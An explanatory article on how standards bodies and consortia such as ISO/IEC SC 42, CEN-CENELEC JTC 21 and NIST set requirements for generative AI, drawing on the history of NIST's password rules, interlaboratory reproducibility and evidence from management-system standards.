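# What standards bodies can specify for generative AI safety and security

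## What do standards bodies and consortia issue for generative AI?

A standard is a document that a recognised body publishes, after an agreed procedure, to set rules or methods for repeated use. Standards specify the thread on a bolt and the shape of a plug, for example, and an international committee set up in 2017 now writes them for artificial intelligence. Following a standard is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. A larger body of published guidelines gives advice on good practice, but auditors cannot certify anyone against it. Government institutes, non-profit groups and consortia of companies write most of these guidelines.

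Much of the recent standards work concerns generative AI. A generative model is a program that has learned from very large collections of text, images, sound or code to produce more of the same kind. An AI agent uses such a model to pursue a goal. Software lets the model use a browser, a mailbox or a command line, and the model receives the result of each step before choosing the next. Both are hard to write standards for because a model can give two different answers to the same question, its developer may replace it within months, and a system that tutors a schoolchild may also help somebody break into a network.

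### Who writes the documents

International standards for AI come mostly from ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, a joint committee of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). ISO lists the American National Standards Institute as the committee's secretariat. The committee's members are countries, each with one vote, according to an overview by its chair, Wael Diab. Its European counterpart, JTC 21, is a joint committee of the standards organisations CEN and CENELEC and drafts the standards that support the European Union's AI Act. ETSI, the European Telecommunications Standards Institute, is the third recognised European standards body, and its AI work deals mainly with security.

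The central US agency is the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a non-regulatory agency within the Commerce Department. It houses CAISSI, the government's centre for AI testing. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre's tasks include signing voluntary agreements with developers, leading unclassified tests for risks such as cyberattacks and chemical or biological weapons, and helping industry develop voluntary standards. The UK AI Security Institute is not a standards body, but it does similar testing for the British government and publishes research on testing methods.

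Industry and volunteer groups issue the rest of the material. MLCommons, a consortium of companies and academics, runs benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is a non-profit community best known for its ranked lists of software security risks, including a list for applications built on language models. The Frontier Model Forum is an association that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023 to work on safety practices for the most capable models. The groups overlap a good deal. ISO names ETSI and MLCommons among the organisations in liaison with SC 42, and companies fund some of these bodies and staff many of their committees.

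### Kinds of document

What these bodies publish varies a great deal in what it pins down.

- Vocabularies fix the meaning of terms. The main one for AI is ISO/IEC 22989, and ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024) records that SC 42 backed a request to make it free of charge, which most ISO standards are not.
- Test methods lay down how to measure a property. The ISO/IEC 24029 series deals with the robustness of neural networks, roughly how well a network's output holds up when its input changes. One part uses mathematical proof, and SC 42 has put forward another that uses statistics.
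- Management-system standards concern the organisation and leave the model alone. Under ISO/IEC 42001 a company assigns responsibilities, assesses risks, keeps records and reviews its own performance. It can do all of that and still ship a bad model.
- Catalogues of security controls list safeguards for an organisation to choose from. NIST's general catalogue is SP 800-53, and NIST (2026) reports a draft outline, published that January, of "overlays" that adapt it to particular uses of AI.
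- Data formats and templates fix how to write information down so that other people, or other people's software, can read it. A label inside an image file that gives its origin needs a format of this kind. So does a summary sheet on a model's training data.
- Limits set a number, such as the most lead that a toy may contain. None of the documents named so far sets one for what a generative model may do.
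- Rules for auditors cover the people who check everyone else. SC 42 agreed in 2022 to ballot a project on requirements for the bodies that audit and certify AI management systems.

### Three strengths of requirement

How demanding a document is depends on the wording of each requirement rather than the kind of document, and the same rule can be written at three strengths. Suppose a standard deals with prompt injection, an attack in which text that a model reads, such as a web page, works as an instruction. The wording below is invented for illustration.

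| Strength | The rule on testing |
|---|---|
| Activity requirement | The provider shall test the agent for prompt injection before release and shall keep a record of the tests. |
| Method requirement | The provider shall run each of the 500 attacks in Annex A ten times against the agent in its release settings, shall score every run by the procedure in Annex B, and shall report the share that succeed. |
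| Result requirement | In the test that Annexes A and B describe, no more than 1% of runs shall succeed. |

An auditor can check the activity requirement by asking for the record, but a company that tries only three attacks also has a record. The method requirement rules out such a small test, because laboratories that follow the annexes each make 5,000 runs. Two laboratories should therefore get similar figures, which lets a buyer compare one agent with another. The buyer still cannot tell from a figure of 4% whether 4% is acceptable, and if real attackers use tricks that Annex A lacks, the figure does not measure how well the agent resists them.

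The result requirement gives a plain pass or fail, but whoever sets the threshold has to justify choosing 1% rather than 5% or 0.1%. If an agent meets 1,000 hostile pages a day and real attacks succeed as often as those in the annex, about ten attacks a day will still succeed against an agent that only just passes. That may be tolerable for an agent that summarises news, but plainly not for one that can move money. Each step up the table therefore needs stronger evidence, first that the activity is worth doing, then that the test is repeatable and measures what it should, and finally that the chosen number separates acceptable systems from unacceptable ones.

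### How a voluntary document gains force

The simplest way to make a standard binding is to put it in a contract. A hospital buying an AI system can write a standard into the purchase agreement, so that a supplier that ignores it is in breach. Governments do the same on a larger scale through procurement. NIST lists an agreement under which its AI centre helps the General Services Administration, the federal purchasing agency, evaluate models at the procurement stage for USAi, a federal AI platform. Insurers can also require a certificate before they offer cover, or charge more without one.

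In negligence cases, courts often have to decide whether the defendant took reasonable care, and a judge can use a published standard as a description of what careful people in the trade do. Following common practice is not a complete defence. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, an American appeals court found tugboat owners at fault for not providing working radio receivers, although few of their competitors provided them.

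Legislation can go further and attach a legal benefit to a particular standard. Under the EU's established procedure, the European Commission asks the European standards organisations to write standards in support of a law. For the AI Act, this is request M/593. JTC 21 drafts the standards, the national members of CEN and CENELEC comment and vote, and the two organisations publish the result. The Commission then checks the text against the law and, if satisfied, submits the standard for reference in the EU's Official Journal, according to its *General FAQ*. Once referenced there, the standard carries a presumption of conformity, which means that a provider that follows it counts as complying with the parts of the law it covers unless an authority can show otherwise. A provider may still comply in another way, but it then has to show from scratch that it meets the law, and many will prefer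 not to.

According to a research brief by the JRC, the Commission's in-house science service, a standard confers the presumption of conformity only once its reference is published in the Official Journal. Publication by CEN and CENELEC is not enough. The first AI standard to meet this condition is EN 18286, which covers quality management for organisations that provide AI systems. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced it in July, and Digital Policy Alert, which tracks regulation, reports that it became applicable as a harmonised standard on 14 October 2026, after a Commission decision in the Official Journal. Because EN 18286 is a management-system standard, the presumption depends on how a provider organises its work, not on test scores.

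The rest of the set is late. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes an "exceptional package of measures" that the two boards adopted in October 2025 to have the key standards ready by the last quarter of 2026. The measures included a small drafting group to finish six of the most delayed texts. But the draft on risk management, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), went out for comment only in May 2026. Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, counts 18 published JTC 21 documents and 35 in development. The published documents include competence requirements for professional AI ethicists.

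The presumption also applies to generative AI only indirectly. The October decision covers the Act's "high-risk" systems, such as software that sorts job applicants, so EN 18286 applies to a language model when someone builds it into such a system. For general-purpose models themselves, the Commission has endorsed a code of practice, which developers may rely on to show compliance until a harmonised standard exists.

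### The US consortium

American guidance has no such legal mechanism behind it and depends more on companies taking part. The main attempt to organise their participation began on 2 November 2023, when NIST (2023) called for members of an AI Safety Institute Consortium. The US government had announced the institute the day before, at a summit in Britain. Applicants had to offer a contribution, such as expertise, models, data or infrastructure, and sign a cooperative research and development agreement, the contract federal laboratories use to share work with outsiders.

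NIST's *A USAISI Workshop*, a set of slides from the consortium's early days, cites the agency's biology consortia as precedents. One of them, Genome in a Bottle, provides authoritative descriptions of benchmark human genomes. The precedent is respectable, but applying it to AI may be a little optimistic. A laboratory can check its sequencing against a reference genome because the genome doesn't change, but nobody has yet produced a reference model known to be safe to a stated degree.

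NIST announced the consortium's launch on 8 February 2024, with more than 200 members. They included the chipmaker AMD and METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced models, and both gave NIST statements of welcome. The early slides had proposed four working groups, including one on society and technology. That group was gone by the launch, when there were five: risk management for generative AI, synthetic content (images, text and sound that AI produces), capability evaluations, red-teaming, and safety and security. Red-teaming means testing a system by acting as an adversary who tries to make it fail or cause harm. LF AI & Data, a branch of the Linux Foundation, had joined the consortium, and White, Malaika and colleagues, writing for it, said that its people were taking part in all five groups.

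Members first met in person in December 2024, by which time there were more than 290 of them. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Consortium Holds First Plenary Meeting* describes what they presented:

- findings on a template with which organisations could voluntarily report how they manage risk under NIST's *Generative AI Profile*, a supplement to the agency's risk-management framework;
- lessons on how to evaluate whether a model could help someone misuse chemistry or biology, covering the model's abilities, the likely threats and the design of the tests;
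- an assessment of the difficulties in protecting models that companies offer as an online service against deliberate misuse.

This is a modest output for 290 organisations over ten months. None of it is a standard, and only the template comes close to something another company could use. Members may well have influenced the guidelines that NIST issued under its own name in the same period, since that was one of the aims, but it is hard to separate their contributions from those of NIST's staff.

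The consortium grew out of an executive order by President Biden, which the 2024 Republican platform promised to repeal (The National, 2026). In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established the AI Safety Institute as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). On 29 May 2026, NIST renamed the consortium the NIST AI Consortium, invited new members, and gave it a focus on measurement, innovation and adoption. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* treats both changes as part of a political shift under President Trump.

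The consortium's name no longer includes "safety", and red-teaming and synthetic content no longer have their own groups. The new plan is nonetheless more closely tied to standards than the old one. One of its six task groups will help write "zero drafts" on testing and evaluation, which are early texts, as thorough as possible, that private standards bodies can use as a starting point. Another will produce templates for documenting datasets, models and tests. A third will build a toolkit for assessing the risks and impacts of AI, and a fourth will list the gaps in evaluation science. A fifth works with IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, on the weaknesses of language models in intelligence analysis. The sixth restarts work on chemical and biological security.

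NIST said in its July 2026 *AI Consortium FAQs* that it expected the consortium's activities to "resume in earnest" that August. In the same document, NIST limits members' public comments about the consortium to one prescribed statement and asks them to submit opinion articles for clearance, so news of the consortium's progress will come mostly from NIST.

### Why US documents now say "super intelligence"

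On 29 September, four months after the consortium changed its name, the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced that President Trump had signed an order replacing "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", or SI, in federal letters, websites, reports and policy documents. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, notes that the order exempts existing rules, contracts and grants, and gives the president's science adviser 60 days to draft a definition for Congress.

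For now, SI means what AI already meant in US law: a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of objectives that humans have set. The term is easy to misread because, as Giella (2026) points out in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, the technology industry usually uses "superintelligence" to mean a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities. Giella also found both terms in use on several departments' websites. California's governor has told state agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence".

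NIST's general page on AI, *Super intelligence* (2017), had its new title by the day after the signing. Newer documents also use the new term, such as the draft SP 2400-801, *Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, which is open for comment until 22 February 2027. Uplift is how much better people do a task with a model than with the means they already had, and "SI" in the title includes the ordinary chatbots of 2026. Older documents such as NIST AI 800-3 keep the old abbreviation. CAISI was also renamed, to CAISSI, but is the same office.

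## What evidence does a practice need before it can be made a standard?

According to a note to the official definition of a standard, standards should rest on the "consolidated results of science, technology, and experience" (quoted in Lane, 2026, *A Possible Approach for Evaluating AI Standards Development*). The note doesn't specify how much science a given rule needs, but six narrower tests make that easier to judge.

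- The practice has a definition precise enough that two people would do, or measure, the same thing. "Test the model thoroughly" has no such definition.
- Any measurement in it has validity, meaning that it measures what it is said to measure.
- The measurement is reproducible, so different laboratories that test the same model get similar results.
- There is evidence that the practice reduces harm. A company can run an excellent test every week and change nothing as a result.
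- The practice will stay useful for longer than the committee takes to write it down.
- An outsider can check whether a company followed it without taking the company's word.

A practice can pass some of these tests and fail others, as NIST's old password advice did. The agency took more than a decade to withdraw that advice.

### The password rules

Press accounts date NIST's password advice to 2003, when Bill Burr was drafting it. The first final edition of *Electronic Authentication Guideline* (Burr and Dodson, 2004) came out on 30 June 2004. *Why Your 'Strong' Password Isn't That Strong* (Reilly, 2017) summarises the advice as mixing letters, numbers and special characters in a password and changing it every 90 days. The worked examples in the guideline's appendix were milder and assumed a change every two years or more, but the strict version spread.

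Burr knew he had little evidence for his recommendations. He looked for data on real passwords but found none, and he was under pressure to finish, according to The Week's *The man responsible for most of your password headaches was wrong*. Alphr's *Much of what I did, I regret* reports that most of what he recommended came from a white paper from the 1980s. In place of data, the appendix used a formula adapted from Claude Shannon's experiments on how well people guess the next letter of an English text. The formula scored passwords in bits of entropy, where a score of *k* bits should mean that a password is as hard to guess as a random pick from 2^*k* possibilities. It gave 4 bits for the first character, 2 bits for each of the next seven, and 1.5 bits for each one from the ninth to the twentieth. It added 6 bits for a rule requiring capitals and non-alphabetic characters, which assumes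 that such a rule makes passwords 64 times harder to guess.

*Testing Metrics for Password Creation Policies*, a 2010 paper by Weir, Aggarwal and colleagues, checked the formula against real passwords. A hacker had posted more than 32 million of them from RockYou, a maker of social network applications. The researchers ranked the passwords in a sample of five million by how common they were, then tried them in that order on a separate sample of a million. At the guideline's lowest level of assurance, an attacker should break into no more than one account in 1,024, or about 0.1%. A seven-character password scores 16 bits, so the formula allows the attacker 2^16 ÷ 1,024 = 64 guesses. Those 64 guesses broke 3.2% of the passwords with at least seven characters. For a minimum of ten characters, the formula allows 2,048 guesses, which broke 7.1%.

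The formula was also wrong in the other direction. It implies that 65,536 guesses would find every password in the seven-character group, yet 50,000 guesses found only about a quarter. People's choices cluster among easily guessed passwords and then thin out, and no adjustment of the bit values can reproduce that pattern. The bonus overstated the benefit of extra characters because people add them predictably. In passwords with a capital letter, about 89% of the seven-letter strings were either all capitals or had only the first letter capitalised. A weakness of the RockYou data is that people may choose better passwords for work than for a social-network game, but that seems unlikely to explain failure rates 33 to 74 times what the formula allowed.

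Regular password changes had even less evidence behind them. Zhang, Monrose and Reiter (2010) believed that their paper, *The Security of Modern Password Expiration*, was the first to measure the practice, which was by then over 25 years old. They had the password histories of more than 7,700 defunct accounts at their university, which had made users change passwords regularly. Starting from an old password, their program tried small edits such as turning a 1 into a 2 or an "s" into a dollar sign. When it could test guesses freely, it found the new password for 41% of accounts, with an expected computing time of under three seconds per account. At a live login, it found the new password for 17% of accounts with fewer than five expected guesses.

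These figures show that forced changes do less than people had assumed, though they still kept this attacker out of most accounts. Zhang and colleagues had no comparable accounts without forced changes, so they could not tell whether the rule also pushes people towards weaker passwords. CIO's *Regular password changes make things worse* reports that NIST took that view in an April 2009 draft, and that researchers at Carleton University in 2015 called the security benefit "relatively minor at best".

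NIST rewrote the guideline in June 2017, largely following British guidance from 2015, as Bentham's Gaze, a blog by university security researchers, pointed out. Burr told the *Wall Street Journal*, "Much of what I did I now regret." The 2017 edition said that services *should not* impose rules on the mix of characters, and the 2025 edition changed this to *shall not*, as Rolling Thunder Security notes. *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) uses "shall not" for strict requirements. It also forbids routine password changes unless there is evidence that the password has been compromised. It requires at least 15 characters where a password is the only protection, and a check of each new password against a list of common or stolen ones. NIST also replaced the entropy estimates with a simpler approach based mainly on length.

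The old rules pass four of the six tests. They were precise, software applied them the same way everywhere, any auditor could check them, and they lasted. They failed on validity and harm, the two tests that need experiments. They probably spread partly because they were so easy to check. Screening out common passwords is the only part that survived, and it is also the part supported by data. Weir and colleagues found that when a list of 50,000 passwords was banned, an attacker with 4,096 guesses could get into 0.85% of accounts. That is still about nine times what the formula allowed, but much better than relying on length alone.

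### How other fields test a test method

Reproducibility is the easiest of the six to quantify, and laboratories that test materials have done so for decades. ISO's *Precision of test methods* (1986) starts from the observation that tests on presumably identical material generally give different results, because nobody can control every factor. ASTM, an American standards organisation, therefore requires all its test methods to include a statement of precision based on an interlaboratory study.

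The organiser takes portions of one uniform batch, say of cement, and sends them to several competent laboratories. Each follows the same written method and repeats the test several times. The organiser then separates two kinds of scatter. The first, s_r, is the standard deviation of repeated results within one laboratory. The second, s_L, is the standard deviation between the laboratories' own averages, which differ because of equipment, staff and readings of the instructions. If the two are independent, their variances add up:

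s_R² = s_r² + s_L²

The reproducibility standard deviation, s_R, measures the spread of single results from different laboratories. ISO's *Accuracy (trueness and precision) of measurement methods and results* (2025) gives the current international method for estimating it.

Two laboratories' results should differ by less than the "reproducibility limit" in 95% of cases, so a larger difference suggests that something is wrong. The difference between two independent results has a standard deviation of √2 × s_R, and 95% of normally distributed differences lie within 1.96 standard deviations of zero. The limit is therefore 1.96 × √2 × s_R, or about 2.8 s_R. A companion part of the same standard, BSI's *Accuracy (trueness and precision) of measurement methods and results*, covers its calculation.

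Suppose an AI test gives scores out of 100, with s_r = 2 points and s_L = 4 points. Then s_R = √(4 + 16), or about 4.5 points, and the limit is about 12 points. Two laboratories could report scores of 78 and 67 for the same model without either making a mistake. If two developers' models are tested in different laboratories, an eight-point gap is therefore only weak evidence of a real difference between them.

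More repetitions would barely lower the limit. Even if each laboratory averaged so many runs that s_r disappeared, s_L would remain and the limit would still be about 11 points. Tighter instructions that halved s_L to 2 points would lower the limit to about 8. For a language model, those instructions would have to cover details such as how prompts are worded, what software surrounds the model and how answers are scored.

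The scatter matters most when there is a pass mark. With these figures, a model whose average across laboratories is five points above the mark would still fail at about one laboratory in eight. A company could also pay three laboratories to run the test and publish only the best score, which would add nearly four points on average. A committee that sets a pass mark without knowing s_R can't tell how often the result will depend on the choice of laboratory.

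AI models are easier to test than cement in one respect, because copies of a frozen model are identical while batches of cement can vary. But ASTM's procedure covers only tests that yield a single number, which excludes much safety work. For example, if human attackers report five weaknesses they found in a model, reducing the report to a count would discard most of its information.

Agreement between laboratories also does not show that a measure is valid. Under the 2004 formula, every laboratory would have calculated the same entropy for a given password, so s_R would have been zero, but the figure would still have been misleading. ASTM's procedure can help reveal a consistent error only where an accepted reference value exists, and AI safety still has no such value.

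### What is different about AI

Bisconti and Galisai (2026), in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*, argue that the difficulty runs deeper than imprecise tests. Standardisation assumes stable methods that independent parties can apply with consistent results, and in their words "AI unsettles this assumption". They give several reasons:

- The same model can give different outputs for the same input. Engineers can suppress this by fixing the random seed and the hardware, but the test then often fails to reflect how the system runs in service.
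- Providers often depend on training data that other people collected and documented badly.
- Evaluation methods are immature, and small changes in the test data can cause large drops in performance.
- Developers update models often, so a single test at launch soon goes out of date.
- For many systems nobody can give an explanation of the inner workings that engineers would accept as proof of safety.

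The first of these is the weakest, because random variation is the reason interlaboratory studies exist. Materials laboratories don't expect two cement cubes to break at exactly the same load. Bisconti and Galisai propose to redefine reproducibility as the stability of measured properties under controlled variation, which is close to what materials laboratories already mean by it. They suggest that laboratories report confidence intervals and the variance across runs and hardware, and that providers supply a packaged test environment so that others can rerun the tests. Their idea of *declared* limits on variance carries a risk, because if providers declare their own limits, some will declare generous ones. An interlaboratory study would give a figure that does not depend on what providers declare.

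Change over time is a more serious problem. A cement sample can be stored unchanged, but a developer may replace an online model before the second laboratory has started work. If the developer keeps one version available for the study, the result applies only to that version. Bisconti and Galisai want standards to state in advance which changes call for a new assessment. They also suggest libraries of realistic attacks and stresses, with periodic updates. The standard could then fix the procedure for updating the library while the contents change, so it would remain usable as new attacks appear. However, results from different versions of the library would not be directly comparable, even if the failure rate were 4% both this year and next.

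The paper's other main proposal is that general standards should define families of tests and leave the thresholds to documents for each sector, because the tolerable error rate depends on what a system is for. This seems right, but setting the thresholds is the hard part, and the sector committees may have no better data for doing it. The proposal is well reasoned, but the paper reports no trial in which laboratories followed such a scheme and compared results.

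### Measuring whether a standard reduces harm

Lane's report, which NIST published in January 2026, examines whether standards achieve their goals, the test that the password rules failed with the worst consequences. Lane, an emeritus professor at New York University, found very little earlier work on this question for standards of any kind, and almost none for emerging technologies. One reason Lane gives is that people often treat publishing a standard as the goal.

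Lane's approach starts from a "theory of change", an explicit chain from the experts' time to the published text, its adoption, and the intended benefit. The evaluator then has to estimate the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without the standard. In an invented example, companies that adopt a standard for testing AI agents see serious incidents fall in a year from 10 to 6 per thousand agents in use. A before-and-after comparison gives an estimate of four incidents prevented per thousand agents. But if incidents at companies that did not adopt the standard fell from 9 to 7 over the same year, two of those four would probably have been avoided anyway. "Difference in differences", which compares the changes in the two groups, therefore gives an estimate of two.

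Even that estimate depends on the groups being alike in the ways that matter. Adoption is voluntary, so careful companies may adopt first, and they may already have been improving faster than others. Adoption is also hard to observe. Lane suggests counting purchases, downloads and citations, surveying potential users, and checking published material for consistency with the standard, though a company can download a document without reading it. A standard that works in one sector may also have no effect in another.

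Nobody has yet applied the approach to a standard, for AI or anything else. Lane's main example is linking records about the same person across databases, where errors are common enough to count. The most serious AI harms have so far been much rarer, so a difference between two small counts would mean little. Direct proof that a standard reduces harm is therefore too much to ask of every new one, since hardly any existing standard could supply it. A committee can reasonably ask for evidence on the steps by which a standard is supposed to reduce harm, such as a trial showing that a security measure stops realistic attacks. It can also start collecting incident data before it publishes the standard, because a baseline is very hard to reconstruct afterwards.

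### Matching the evidence to the requirement

The six tests do not bear equally on the three strengths of requirement.

| Test | Activity requirement | Method requirement | Result requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition | The task and the record to keep | Every step that affects the outcome | The same, plus the pass mark |
| Validity | Applies only if the rule relies on a measurement | Evidence that the score tracks the real property | Evidence that it does so near the pass mark |
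| Reproducibility | Not needed | A known s_R | An s_R small enough for the pass mark to mean something |
| Less harm | A good reason to expect it, at modest cost | Evidence that people make better decisions with the results | Evidence that systems that pass do less harm than those that fail |
| Stability | The task stays worth doing | The method survives new models and attacks | The pass mark survives them too |
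| Outside check | Inspect the record | Repeat the test | Repeat it on the version in use |

The password rule "Every password shall contain a capital, a digit and a symbol" is a result requirement, but the evidence for it would barely have supported an activity requirement, such as telling agencies to study how guessable their users' passwords were and record the findings.

One objection is that gathering this evidence takes too long. Companies will release agents this year whether or not a committee has finished its interlaboratory study, and a rough standard may prevent some harm in the meantime. Burr could have made the same argument. The White House budget office had called for technical guidance and agencies were putting services online, so it would have been useless to tell them to wait for data.

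But a committee usually has options short of a full standard. An activity requirement needs much less evidence than a method or a limit, so the committee can issue one early and add the others once studies support them. Where nobody knows the right threshold, Bisconti and Galisai suggest staged release, in which the provider opens the system to a few users, with safeguards and monitoring, and widens access if no sign of trouble appears. This limits the damage from a mistake and produces some of the missing data.

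A poor standard can also do harm. It uses up people's time and goodwill for safety work, reassures buyers who ought to worry, and is slow to remove. Thirteen years passed between the first edition of NIST's guideline and the 2017 retreat. Where a law gives a standard a presumption of conformity, a company that follows a bad one may count as having met its legal duty.

The objection still has some force for very large, irreversible harms. A company can meet an activity requirement with perfunctory work, and incident data comes too late if the first incident is the catastrophe. In such cases a strict limit may be justified even on weak evidence. But setting one means judging how much risk the public should bear, which a legislature or regulator is better placed to do than a technical committee. Whoever sets the limit should call it provisional, explain the number and fix a review date. NIST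 could have done that with the 6-bit bonus in 2004 and immediately required a cap on the number of guesses and a list of banned passwords, the two measures that had a clear rationale.

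## How far can risk management, record-keeping and incident reporting be specified?

Most requirements in AI standards so far are management-system requirements, which cover how a company runs itself. The company sets a policy, carries it out, reviews the results at intervals, corrects the cause of any fault and starts again. This pattern comes from ISO 9001, the quality-management standard used by companies of every kind. An old criticism in the trade is that a firm could meet ISO 9001 while making a dangerous product, provided that it made every unit the same way and kept records.

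The joke is a little unfair, because ISO 9001 also expects a firm to find out what its customers need. But it is true that the standard governs how the firm makes decisions and leaves the firm to decide how safe the product must be.

### Five documents that leave the level of risk to the company

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) divides risk management into four functions. "Govern" covers policies and responsibilities, "map" sets out a system's context and what could go wrong, "measure" assesses those risks, and "manage" decides what to do about them. The framework is voluntary and explicitly does not prescribe how much risk an organisation should tolerate.

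Its supplement for generative AI, the *Generative AI Profile* (NIST AI 600-1), lists 12 risks, from confident false statements to help with chemical and biological weapons, and suggests just over 200 actions. One is to red-team a system against attacks such as prompt injection, but the profile does not specify how many attacks to try or how many may succeed. Most of the actions would be activity requirements if they were mandatory.

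The framework's list of risks may also change for reasons unrelated to new evidence about AI. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove the framework's references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion, and a revised version is in progress. The profile's 12 risks include information integrity, harmful bias and environmental impacts, so a consistent revision would have to change the profile too. A company that built its risk register on NIST's headings may then have to redo it.

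ISO/IEC 42001 is a standard that auditors certify companies against. Besides the usual policy, roles and records, it requires an assessment of how a system may affect people and society. A company must also state which of the 38 controls in an annex it applies and justify leaving out the rest.

The European quality-management standard, EN 18286, borrows heavily from ISO/IEC 42001. Notes in the draft for public consultation, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), mark the clauses on leadership, policy and objectives as modified versions of those in ISO/IEC 42001, and the clause on records of corrective action as identical. But the two standards have different purposes. A company using ISO/IEC 42001 chooses its own objectives for AI, while the European standard derives them from the law. It also defines quality as fulfilling regulatory requirements, which CMS's *The first draft AI Act standard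 for public consultation* points out replaces customer satisfaction.

Product-safety law should rule out a plainly unsafe product, such as a concrete lifejacket. But the AI Act requires only an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity for high-risk systems, and sets no numerical threshold. The delayed European standards on risk management, data and accuracy are supposed to fill in some of the detail.

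The fifth document is the safety and security chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. It covers only the most capable models, which the Act classes as posing "systemic risk". Companies that sign the code write a framework for identifying, analysing and reducing such risks, then a report on each model before release, and give both to the Commission's AI Office. The chapter covers testing and security in more detail than the other four documents, but each company still defines the levels of risk it will accept.

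| Document | Status in December 2026 | What a company gains by following it |
|---|---|---|
| AI RMF 1.0 | Published January 2023, under revision | Nothing formal |
| NIST AI 600-1 | Published July 2024 | Nothing formal |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Published December 2023 | A certificate, if it passes an audit |
| EN 18286 | Published July 2026 | A presumption that it meets the parts of the AI Act covered |
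| EU code, safety and security chapter | Published July 2025 | A recognised way to show compliance with the Act |

Even though prEN 18286 sets no limit on what a system may do, it took more than three years to go from request to publication. The Commission asked for the European standards in May 2023, but the proposal for this one was not approved until October 2024, according to adamleonsmith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*. The final vote closed on 11 June 2026, as recorded in iTeh Standards' catalogue entry *Artificial intelligence* (2026).

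### One risk, followed through the European standard

Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants using another supplier's language model. One risk is that the software marks people down for employment gaps, which would hurt women returning from maternity leave. The middle column below follows the October 2025 draft, whose wording may differ from the published standard. The entries in the right column are invented.

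| Stage | What the provider must write down | Example entry |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The intended use, and misuse it can reasonably foresee | Ranks applicants for a recruiter to review; some recruiters will reject low scorers unread |
| Responsibility | A specific role that answers for risk management and approves the safeguards | Head of product safety |
| Risk | The probability and severity of the harm | Likely without safeguards; severe, because applicants would rarely find out |
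| Requirement | A clear, verifiable property of the system | A one-year gap shall lower the score by no more than 2 points out of 100, on average |
| Test | The conditions, the method, the limit for acceptance and the result | 1,000 pairs of CVs, identical except for the gap; average difference 1.4 points; pass |
| Supplier | Criteria for choosing suppliers, and records of their performance | The model's supplier gives 30 days' notice of a new version |
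| Change | A review of what each modification does to the risk | New version tested; average difference 3.1 points; not released |
| Use | A monitoring plan that defines a breach | Employers report interview rates each quarter; a fall of a fifth for returning mothers is a breach |
| Serious incident | An investigation, and a report to the authorities | Report due within 15 days |

The provider chose the 2-point limit. Another provider could choose 10, give its reasons and conform equally well. The draft requires reproducible tests and "numerical limits, ranges or other suitable and verifiable measures" for accepting their results, but the provider sets the limits and chooses the method.

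The choice of method can matter as much as the limit. If the differences within pairs of CVs have a standard deviation of 12 points, the average over 1,000 pairs has a standard error of 12 ÷ √1,000, or about 0.4 points. The 95% confidence interval around the result of 1.4 runs from about 0.7 to 2.1, so the system passes if the limit applies to the average and fails if it applies to the top of the interval. If the provider had tested only 100 pairs, the standard error would be 1.2 points, and a system with a true difference of 3 points would pass about one time in five. An auditor would find a plan, a limit and a result in all of these cases.

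The records still have some value. If a rejected applicant complains two years later, an investigator can use them to establish that the provider knew of the risk, who approved the safeguard, which version the employer was using and who else received that version. The draft also requires a provider that finds a fault to look for similar faults elsewhere, which matters when a dozen products use the same model. A manager who has to sign off on a risk may examine it more carefully, but may also learn to describe it blandly.

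The draft uses weaker wording for provisions that would let outsiders or staff raise objections. In standards, "should" marks only a recommendation and "can" a possibility. Under the draft, providers "should consider" consulting interested parties about fundamental rights, although one of its examples calls consulting workers about recruitment software essential. A provider "can" also set up a channel for staff to raise concerns. The draft describes this channel in some detail, including protection from reprisals, but a provider without one would still conform.

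### What happened in other industries

No study seems to have tested whether an AI management standard reduces harm, for example by comparing incident rates at companies with and without ISO/IEC 42001. The nearest evidence comes from factories and other workplaces, which have used standards of the same design since the late 1980s.

In *Quality Management and Job Quality*, Levine and Toffel (2010) followed nearly 1,000 companies in California, pairing those that adopted ISO 9001 with similar ones that did not. The adopters were far less likely to go out of business, and the survivors grew faster in sales, employment and pay. Their injury rates fell slightly, but the total cost of their injuries did not.

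The last result is the most relevant to AI safety, and it is not encouraging. ISO 9001 is not a safety standard, so even a small fall in injuries is a modest success. But if injuries become slightly less frequent while their total cost stays the same, the system may be preventing minor injuries and missing serious ones. The result may also be noise, and matching cannot fully correct for careful companies adopting the standard first.

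*Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (2012), by the same two researchers and Matthew Johnson, used a stronger design. California's safety regulator had randomly chosen some workplaces in hazardous industries for inspection, and the study compared 409 of them with 409 similar workplaces that had been eligible but not chosen. Injury rates fell by 9.4% relative to the comparison group, and injury costs fell by 26%. The two studies measured different things in different companies, so their figures are not directly comparable. Still, a visit from an inspector who could order changes and impose fines had a clearer effect on injuries than a management system did.

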